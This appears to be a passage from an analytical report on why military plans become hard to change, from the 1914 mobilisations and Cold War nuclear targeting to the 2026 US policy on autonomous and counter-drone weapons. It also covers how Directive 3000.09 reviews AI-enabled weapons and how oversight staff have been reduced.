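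Earlier reviewers each had some of Miller's advantages. Kistiakowsky had full access, but only for a short visit, and he left office with Eisenhower soon afterwards. McNamara had a defence secretary's authority and understood the arithmetic, but he had no civilian staff to check the plan target by target. The 1972 panel had a secretary's support and wrote good guidance, but others had to turn it into planned attacks. Miller had held his post for several years before the cuts came, his staff could check the planners' work in detail, and Cheney backed him. The collapse of the Warsaw Pact also made the planners' objections harder to sustain. One successful case cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Miller was already in his post when the Cold War was at its height, but the deep cuts came only later, so he would probably have achieved less without the change in Europe. But the end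 of the Cold War alone would have removed targets without revealing that the plan assigned 69 weapons to one of them.

Civilians' access to information may explain less than this history suggests. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of how US civilians deal with military advice, compares decisions on special forces, cyber operations and nuclear policy. Civilians deferred to the military both when it had a near monopoly on information and when they had good alternative sources. Barack Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and heard a range of expert views, yet the outcome was largely the one the military preferred. The study attributes this deference to politics, because opposing military advice is politically damaging and agreeing with it offers protection if things go wrong. That explanation fits McNamara's remark about a rebellion and Eisenhower's approval of a targeting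 policy that appalled him. It fits Kissinger less well, since he pressed for change for five years and the officers in Omaha kept information from him.

Secrecy and political caution can also reinforce each other. A secretary who knows only that a plan seems excessive has to set his own impression against the judgement of the Joint Chiefs. His argument is much easier to win if he knows that the plan aims 17 weapons at a base that is closed for most of the year. But Kaplan thinks that the figure of 3,000 was still inflated and that Miller stopped there because he could go no lower politically.

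## Why a plan becomes costly to change

A plan may be hard to change for reasons other than secrecy, which cannot explain why Franklin Miller's staff stopped cutting the nuclear plan where they did. Many units may depend on one another's timing, organisations may draw money and careers from the plan, or the rules may require whoever objects to prove their case. Each of these can be a good reason to leave a plan alone, which makes them harder for outsiders to judge.

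### The trains of August 1914

On 1 August 1914 Germany ordered its army to mobilise. Soon afterwards a telegram arrived from the German ambassador in London, suggesting that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, refused. By his own later account, he told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that the result would be a disorderly crowd without supplies. Wilhelm answered, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer." The uncle was the elder Moltke, who had won the wars of 1866 and 1870.

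The German plan sent seven of the country's eight armies west. An army corps needed about 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies, as Barbara Tuchman notes in *The Guns of August* (1962). The railway staff would have needed free track, unloading stations and food stores in the east to send one corps there instead, and each train they moved would have taken another train's slot. The General Staff had stopped updating its alternative plan, for a main deployment against Russia, in 1913. When the Kaiser asked for an eastern deployment, his officers had no current timetable for one.

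Hermann von Staabs, who ran the General Staff's railway section, claimed after the war that he could have put four of the seven western armies in the east by 15 August. He had a professional reputation to defend, and nobody could test the claim. Even by his figures, the change would have taken two weeks and left Germany weak on both fronts for part of that time. The question became moot that night, when London made clear that there had been a misunderstanding and Wilhelm let Moltke continue in the west.

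Russia had faced a similar problem a few days earlier. Its ministers wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany, and on 24 and 25 July they agreed in principle to mobilise only the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts. The army had no detailed plan for this. The Warsaw district bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, so leaving it out would expose part of the Austrian front, while including it would threaten Germany. Units also drew reservists and railway wagons from several districts, and officers warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next afternoon when his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, pressed him.

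Historians and political scientists disagree about how much these plans mattered. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder traces the plans to the interests and habits of general staffs. A staff that attacks first can set the pace of a campaign, so it has to guess less about the enemy. An ambitious offensive also supports its claims to money, prestige and independence from civilians. Snyder argues that such staffs discounted evidence that their offensives would fail. In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), Jack Levy examined the narrower idea that armies carry out the routine they have prepared because they have no other. He found that routines contributed to the war but could not explain the rigidity without political and psychological causes.

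In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (*International Security*, winter 1990–91), Marc Trachtenberg argues that political leaders knew general mobilisation would very probably mean war. He rejects the view that a military machine dragged them into it. On his reading, Sazonov accepted the generals' case because he had already concluded that war was unavoidable, and he understood how Germany would respond.

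Trachtenberg seems right about what the leaders knew. The Tsar's cancellation also shows that a political order could still stop a general mobilisation on its first evening. But their knowledge did not give them more options. Nicholas could choose a measure his army had prepared or one it had not, and choosing the unprepared measure would have made the prepared one harder to carry out later. So a plan can influence a decision without forcing it, by making one choice much easier than the others.

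Moltke's refusal on 1 August was reasonable, because trains were about to move and a mistake could have left Germany defenceless. The decision to judge is his staff's choice in 1913 to drop the plan for an eastern deployment. The staff argued that the plan would rarely be useful, since France was Russia's ally and would probably fight. An observer at the time could have asked how many officers the plan occupied each year and what the army would do if France stayed out. If the Kaiser heard the answers and accepted the risk, he was as responsible for the rigidity as Moltke. If he was never consulted, the staff had removed a political option to save itself work.

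### Kaysen's smaller strike

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to Berlin. US planners had prepared a series of ground operations to reopen it, and if those failed, the prepared next step was SIOP-62. On 5 September Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had been working for McGeorge Bundy for about a month, sent a memorandum to Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. Kaysen asked whether the President would really order an attack that planners expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population because Soviet troops had beaten back three Western divisions. The White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) contains the memorandum and its annexes.

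He sketched a different attack, on the smallest set of targets whose loss would stop the Soviet Union from launching a nuclear attack on the United States. He counted 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases, and eight missile sites with two aim points each, for a total of 88 aim points, compared with 1,077 in SIOP-62. The first wave would hit the 62 aim points at the home bases and missile sites, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. Other aircraft would reach the staging bases an hour later.

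Kaysen then calculated that the first wave needed 55 bombers. He assumed that 21 pairs of points were close enough together for one aircraft to hit both, so 41 aircraft could cover all 62 points, and he added a margin for losing a quarter of the force on the way. The bombers would cross the Soviet frontier at low altitude and at many separate places to avoid radar. He estimated that the raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000. The United States would hold back much of its force and tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that his cities were safe as long as he spared American ones.

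Kaysen wrote in the sketch that a third of the bombers would hit two targets each, but 41 aircraft can cover 62 points only if 21 of them, about half, do so. If only a third could, the raid would need 47 bombers over their targets and 63 at the start. A planning staff would probably have caught this error quickly, but other weaknesses would have taken months to examine. Kaysen called his allowance for losses arbitrary, and it included no losses to Soviet air defences. The Soviets might have had more missile sites than he counted, or might have moved their bombers. If they detected the raid early, they could launch most of their force, and he estimated that even a few megatons on New York and Chicago would kill between 5 and 13 million Americans.

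Under the SIOP, crews knew their targets and routes. Planners had timed the attacks and aimed different kinds of weapon from different bases at the same target, so that one failure would not spare the target. No crew had rehearsed Kaysen's raid. To order it in a crisis, the President would have had to take bombers out of the SIOP, commit them to an untested scheme, and accept a weaker SIOP if the scheme failed. Kaysen knew this, and he attached a draft order asking for full alternative plans under twelve headings, from target lists to base requirements, with a progress report by 25 September.

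Preparation made it possible to carry out SIOP-62, but it did not make the plan's forecasts reliable. According to the White House study, the calculations of damage to the Soviet bloc left out the possibility that Soviet weapons would destroy American bases first. One scheme gave precise percentages and the other gave figures that were openly guesses, so a reader comparing them could easily have mistaken the precision for evidence.

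Even stopping the prepared plan was risky. Bombers took about six hours to reach the line where they would wait for a final order. If Washington recalled them there because the alarm was false, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again. By then the alert force, a third of the total, and a further 22 per cent would have launched. Planners had given the aircraft still at their bases targets meant for a later wave. Kaysen feared that leaders might refuse to recognise a false alarm because turning back would leave the country weak for some hours.

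The planners had one good coordination argument for a single plan. A surprise attack might cut off the surviving crews from their commanders, and with several plans on file the crews would not know which to follow. This problem matters a great deal for retaliation, but much less for the case Kaysen had in mind, in which the President starts the attack himself while communications are working.

Planners who say they cannot change a plan quickly because its parts must be coordinated should say how long the change would take, so that observers can check whether they have started. The record after 1961 is mixed. Planners had SIOP-63's new options ready within about a year, but the limited options that Miller looked for in the 1980s were still missing. Coordination alone cannot explain that delay, because rewriting a timetable does not take twenty years.

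The same check would work for the strait plan. Staff can redraw the drones' patrol boxes on a screen in a morning, but the destroyers' safety zones, the merchant ships' routes and the host country's flight permissions may all depend on the old boxes. If the command says it cannot move the boxes, reviewers can ask for a list of everyone who would have to adjust and how long each would need. If the longest adjustment is a three-month negotiation over flight permissions, that is a reason to wait three months. If nobody has opened the negotiation by then, reviewers should look for another explanation for the delay.

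### A command that does not yet exist

People whose budgets and promotions depend on a plan have a reason to defend it, as Strategic Air Command defended its target list. The Pentagon's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could acquire the same kind of interest in drones. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced it on 30 September 2026, and Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command.

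As of early December 2026 the command did not exist. Hegseth has set up a team, Project Agincourt, which is supposed to bring it into initial operation by 1 October 2027. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the team. The National Law Review, which describes the command as a concept, reads Title 10 as allowing the President to create the headquarters under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, much as Donald Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. On that reading, the Senate would still have to confirm the commander.

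Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports instead that a new combatant command must be authorised in law. The National Law Review is probably the better guide, since it cites the section that gives the President the power to create one. The disagreement matters less for the unusual powers Hegseth wants the command to have. These cover buying and deploying autonomous systems, which the armed services normally do, and some of them may well require legislation in either case.

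Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would authorise Congress's own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget line, dedicated career fields and authority over operational testing. The House has no matching provision, and in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as shaky. The Pentagon went ahead anyway. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, told staff to confer with Congress about the new powers by the end of December and to send the President a candidate for commander by 7 January. If Congress passes nothing, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

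Funding is the larger doubt. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion in the spring for its existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 200 times the roughly $226 million the group had previously received. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that House appropriators put $1 billion for the group in the regular spending bill.

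Hegseth said in October that roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems would come from a separate $350 billion package. The administration hopes to pass that package through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House had by then backed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The start-up money for the command depends on the same package, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not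 Going To Happen’*.

Any claim about how the command would affect standing plans is therefore a prediction. Regional commands would presumably still write plans like the one for the strait. The new headquarters might supply the drones, test them and advise on how many a plan needs. If its budget grew with that number, it would have a reason to prefer a plan with forty drones to one with twenty. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the Senate's version to act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, expects it to seek a wider mission, as other commands have. Both men argue by analogy with older commands, and their comments appear in *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, a Common Dreams opinion piece critical of the proposal.

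For at least the first few years, a four-star advocate could just as plausibly make it easier to remove an obsolete weapon from an old plan. The armed services already have organisations and careers built around ships, tanks and crewed aircraft, and the people in them also have plans to defend. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the money for cheap drones if the large package failed. The advocate would become an obstacle later, once officers had spent ten years in the new career fields.

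Some of that dependence is forming without the joint headquarters. In June the Department of War's memorandum *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* set up an office to coordinate unmanned systems. Its duties now include recommending how to shift investment towards autonomy. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and more career posts for robotics and autonomous units in several branches, according to the National Law Review. Even if Congress blocked the joint headquarters, the people in these offices and posts could still have an interest in plans that use drones.

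An organisation can be right to resist changes to a plan it depends on. Operators need years of training, a production line that closes may not reopen, and the people who use a weapon usually know its limits best. Requirements that change every budget cycle waste money and can leave units with equipment they cannot maintain.

An observer can test for entrenchment here by recording the organisation's reasons now. The November memo gives one when it describes the command's mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", or making an enemy spend more to defeat the drones than they cost. If a drone costs $50,000 and the cheapest weapon that reliably stops it costs $200,000, the exchange favours the drone. If a rival then fields an interceptor for $20,000, this reason for buying the drones no longer holds. The command would be defending its budget if it kept asking for the same number of the same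 drones without offering a better reason, but not if it cut the order or showed that the drones were still worth having as scouts.

Better equipment allows a similar check. If a new sensor lets one drone watch two of the strait's patrol boxes, the plan should need closer to twenty drones than forty, unless the planners can explain what the others are for. Outsiders can follow prices and quantities in budget documents, but only someone with access to the plan can see whether the number of drones it requires has fallen.

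### Who has to give reasons

A rule about who bears the burden of proof can protect a decision even when no timetable or budget depends on it. If a weapon stays in service until an objector proves it harmful, it stays whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Hegseth moved the burden in this direction for counter-drone equipment, which detects, jams or shoots down drones, in a memorandum dated 28 September 2026 that the Pentagon released on 2 October (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

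*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists the main rules. Officials who approve equipment must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request, they must send a written explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If they do nothing for 30 days, the request is not automatically approved, but the requester notifies the secretary's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

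Other provisions make earlier approvals easier to reuse. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also draw on test results and clearances from other services and agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

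Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The correction concerned legal review. The earlier text gave a deputy general counsel, a senior Pentagon lawyer for programmes of this kind, a part in coordinating legal support and fielding reviews. The new version drops that official and routes completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. It may only be tidying, but the lawyers' paperwork now goes through a task force that exists to get the equipment out faster.

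The memorandum governs fielding, which means getting equipment approved and delivered to units. It does not change the rules on when a commander may jam or shoot down a drone. For bases inside the United States, those rules include guidance from December 2025, which the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarises. The memorandum is also separate from NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses in connection with autonomous weapons.

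Fielding rules still matter for plans, because a command can plan only with equipment it has or expects to have. Once a system is in a plan, anyone who objects to it has to show a material change and a new risk to reopen the safety review, and has to show the command what would replace the system to get it removed. Software updates make it harder to establish whether a material change has occurred. The maker of a jammer may update its recognition model every few weeks, and somebody has to decide whether an update is material before anyone has tested it.

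How much this shift matters depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Suppose fielding a faulty system does *L* times as much harm as holding back a sound one. A reviewer who wants to limit the expected harm should refuse whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). If a fault would be nine times as harmful as a delay, because the jammer might interfere with airliners near a civilian airport, the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10 per cent. But an official who must sign a refusal, and knows that it will count as a risk, may refuse only when a fault is more likely than not, and so approve every system with a 10 to 50 per cent chance of a fault.

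The same arithmetic supports putting the burden on the objector in some cases. If armed drones are attacking a base every night, delay may do as much harm as a faulty jammer, so *L* falls to 1 and the reviewer should refuse only above 50 per cent anyway. Hegseth's case is strongest for bases that face frequent incursions and for equipment that other units have already tested. When two services tested the same sensor, they learned little from the second test. Requiring reasons is also fair in itself, because when an official could block a request for months without explanation, the requester didn't know what to correct.

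The department's release requires a written rationale for a denial but mentions none for an approval. The memorandum would be fairer to objectors if approvals also required one. A later reviewer could then see which tests the approving official had relied on and whether they still applied. For example, a jammer may have been approved because it worked safely at a desert base, and another command may now want to reuse that approval beside an airport.

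Records kept under the new rules could show whether the rules protect bad decisions. The task force will hold the written refusals, and the secretary's office will know which requests went unanswered for 30 days. Refusals could fall because requests improved or because officials stopped objecting. Independent testers could find out which had happened by rechecking a random sample of approved systems. If the share with serious faults stayed level while refusals fell, the old reviews had been wasting time.

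Entrenchment is easier to spot in interim approvals, because each has an end date. An official who extends one after the longer tests have found no problems has a new reason for doing so. If the tests are still unfinished at the third extension, and the only remaining argument for extending is that nobody has proved the system dangerous, the approval has become entrenched.

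## How defence departments review AI-enabled weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets out who must agree before the US military develops or fields a weapon that can choose its own targets. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest public text found is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to approve each attack, and the directive bans no weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, whose office received the requests for review, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

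### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on who picks the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The glossary's example of such a group is a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify.

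An operator who sends the strait drones against four minelayers that have just left harbour together is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the unit loads profiles of three types of boat and lets the drones search the patrol boxes, the same drones are autonomous. The classification is unclear if an operator selects the whole flotilla while its thirty boats are spread along 200 kilometres of coast, and the drones find them one at a time over six hours. The boats may count as a group, but the software does most of the finding and recognising. The glossary sets no limit on the size of a group or on the time between the operator's choice and the attack.

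A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior review, but several kinds of system are exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if nobody intends to use them autonomously. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, occupied bases or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only materiel (broadly, equipment and not people). Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does.

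The defensive exemptions apply to the situations where the case for advance authority is strongest. They seem to cover Aegis in its automatic mode and a Patriot battery set to automatic fire, like the one that shot down a US Navy Hornet in 2003. They probably also cover much counter-drone equipment. A supervised interceptor that guards a base can reach its unit without senior review, though it still goes through the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth has told officials to speed up.

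The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official said they believed the 2012 version had already excluded cyber. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons probably matters most for AI, because a command would apparently not need senior review to adopt stand-alone software that proposes targets, as Maven does. The law of war and other department rules on AI would still apply.

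CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would cover the systems that reportedly shape most target lists, but it would also send a lot of software to a few busy officials for review. The department would need a way to distinguish programs that nominate people for attack from those that sort photographs.

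### What the officials must verify

Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group supports these officials, with members from their offices, the general counsel, the department's AI office, the operational testers and the Joint Staff, including its plans directorate. The directive does not include the combatant commands in the group, although they will use the weapons.

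At the development stage, officials check that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the operator's intentions, and to stop or ask for further input if it cannot. Its targeting logic must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The developer also needs a plan for realistic tests, protection against tampering and a preliminary legal review.

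Before a weapon is fielded, its developer must provide evidence that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves unexpectedly. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Officials also check that the legal review is complete and that monitoring will detect changes in the environment, the data or how units use the weapon.

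The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some flexibility is sensible, because a weapon for empty ocean does not need the same standard as one for a shipping lane. But the directive does not require the officials to publish the level they accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were.

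In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. A waiver removes the approvals and the checks that go with them, but the armed services still have separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The text does not define urgent need. It also sets no expiry date for waivers, so a weapon that entered service this way could stay in a plan long after the emergency. The interim approvals for counter-drone equipment do have an end date.

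### The strait drones in both reviews

Suppose the officials approve the drones for attacks on minelayers and fast attack boats in coastal waters. In tests, they saw the drones stay inside a patrol box and stop when their time ran out. The command later chooses the boxes and the six-hour limit, probably in an annex that the policy staff see late, if at all.

| Question | Senior review of the drone | Review of the strait plan |
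|---|---|---|
| Can the drone keep to a set area and time? | Required | Not required |
| Does the operation serve the President's guidance at acceptable risk? | Not required | Required |
| Is six hours the right limit in this strait? | Not required | Not required |
| How low may the unit set the recognition score? | Not required, though tests will have used some score | Not required |
| How many civilian vessels will the drones meet each day? | Only as part of the intended environment | Only if planners list it as an assumption |
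| Who may extend the limit or switch to automatic fire? | Procedures for switching, but not who may order it | Not required |

The traffic question shows how much can depend on these gaps. Suppose the developer tested the drones in waters with 50 civilian vessels a day, a fortieth of the strait's traffic. Both places fit the description "coastal waters". If the same drones had an error rate of 1 in 10,000 in both, automatic fire would cause a wrongful attack every 200 days on average in the test waters and every five days in the strait. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be 14 per cent in the test waters and almost 100 per cent in the strait, assuming errors are independent.

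The directive offers some protection. Combatant commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its testing and approval. A modified version needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. But the rule on new reviews applies only to modified weapons. If the drones are unmodified and traffic is forty times as heavy, the command that wants to use them must judge whether their approval still covers them. A careful commander might well decide that it does not.

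That list of changes also omits the recognition score, which a unit can lower without changing the algorithm. The director of operational testing can order more tests when a weapon has a new or revised "operating state". The director might treat a lower score as a new or revised state, but would have to learn of it first.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003 found a fault of this kind in Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile, which was too broad. The people planning the invasion could have matched the profile to the threat from Iraq, but a general review of the weapon could not have done so before anyone knew where the battery would fight.

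The under secretary for policy takes part in both reviews, so the department could connect them without creating a new body. Each weapon approval could state the heaviest traffic, the longest period of operation and the lowest score that the tests support. A command would then have to say in its plan whether it expected to go beyond these limits. The directive does not require this, and the 2020 instruction on plans does not list it among the under secretary's checks. Commanders might object that they cannot predict a war so precisely, but they could still be allowed to go beyond the limits if a named officer recorded the reason.

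### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Searches on 4 December found no published update. The department may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules could stay secret even if the department publishes the directive.

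Officials could use the memorandum to defend either a stricter or a looser directive. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but it also calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and have passed rigorous tests. It neither protects the senior review nor orders its removal. Horowitz, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, assessed the memorandum with a colleague, Nguyen, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The introduction notes that accountability for AI lies with the military chain of command and not with external regulators. Others are therefore less likely to catch an error that the department's own reviewers miss.

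A yearly review could stop the directive from becoming entrenched. More than ten years passed between the 2012 edition and its replacement, and officials would now have to consider each year whether the text still fits the technology. However, the order does not require officials to re-examine weapons they have already approved, or the plans that use them. The strait drones could remain in service under a 2023 approval even if the rules for new drones changed every year.

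### The new targeting doctrine

Planners also work from joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is not classified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the revision and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output, holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use, and includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for decisions made with AI but does not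 provide them.

The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Joint Staff said the revision resulted from several years' work, including exercises and wargames. The reply is compatible with the new chapter because the reply describes current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But the practice is stricter than Directive 3000.09 requires, since the directive allows weapons to select and engage targets if the right officials agree. The Pentagon could therefore abandon the practice without amending the directive. The meaning of the reply also depends on what counts as AI, since Patriot can already select and engage a target in its automatic mode.

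Doctrine does not approve weapons or authorise attacks, but it will probably influence standing plans through staff officers. They may begin to design operations in which people supervise a process they used to start themselves. A command might then want to make autonomous use of a weapon that officials had exempted as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids this without specific approval, but someone has to recognise that the weapon's role has changed.

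### What auditors found in ten projects

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its report *Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of that February. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about ten selected uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. NPR describes the respondents as ten officials. Their projects included target recognition and tools for tactical decisions.

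Four officials said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets from 2021, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

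Ten chosen projects out of 378 cannot show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about later monitoring, and identifying a risk can also be a sign of careful work. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because Directive 3000.09 makes a monitoring regime a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon. The published accounts do not establish whether any of the ten systems needed senior review.

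Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Still, the directive requires reviewers of an autonomous weapon to verify that its AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy. The standard is therefore a condition of approval for a drone that selects a boat as a target, but closer to advice for software that recommends the target to a person.

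The Responsible AI Division, which should help projects meet the standard, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the 2022 strategy were still incomplete by April 2026.

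The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing. By 22 October, only eight days after publication, it had done neither. Hegseth had set out the Pentagon's position on the underlying trade-off in January, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The head of the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. This may bring the office closer to the engineers. It also puts the office, which is supposed to monitor AI in autonomous weapons, under one of the officials who approve the development of those weapons.

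### Fewer testers, lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Both reviews depend on people who can find faults, and since 2025 the department has reduced or disrupted several of the groups that do this work. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the director of operational testing to 46 people, roughly half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Under Directive 3000.09, this office helps set test standards for autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and decides what further tests a software change needs. The armed services do most of the testing themselves, so the cut does not end testing, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to question the results.

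That December, the Government Accountability Office separately criticised the Pentagon's testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that department-wide policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. These practices matter particularly for software, because a single large test before fielding is weak evidence of how the version a unit installs six months later will perform.

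Responsibility for testing drones may also move closer to the people who want them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Operators make good testers in that they know how a weapon fails in bad weather or when its user is tired. But a task force that has promised to deploy a drone by a set date has a reason to call a fault minor, so an independent office should be able to repeat its tests.

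The services' lawyers review new weapons. Under the department's law of war policy, legal advisers at the commands review operation plans and rules of engagement. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. Later that year he agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. A junior lawyer might now hesitate to recommend against a weapon that the secretary wants quickly, though neither decision is evidence that a particular review became weaker.

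The counter-drone memorandum adds time pressure by setting a 10-day target for legal reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive legal review. That is reasonable for a sensor that only warns a guard. But if an automatic interceptor uses the sensor's output to aim, the sensor's errors become part of the weapon's errors, so lawyers should examine the two together.

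Specialists in civilian harm are not represented in the directive's working group, so they have influence mainly through plans and target lists. In early 2025 the department began to wind down its programme for this work, and by the time of the Minab strike Central Command had almost no such staff left. The April 2026 doctrine contains more guidance on civilian harm than the edition it replaced, but commands have fewer specialists to apply it.

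### Legal review under Article 36

More than 170 states, including Britain, China and Russia, have a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons as its own policy since the 1970s.

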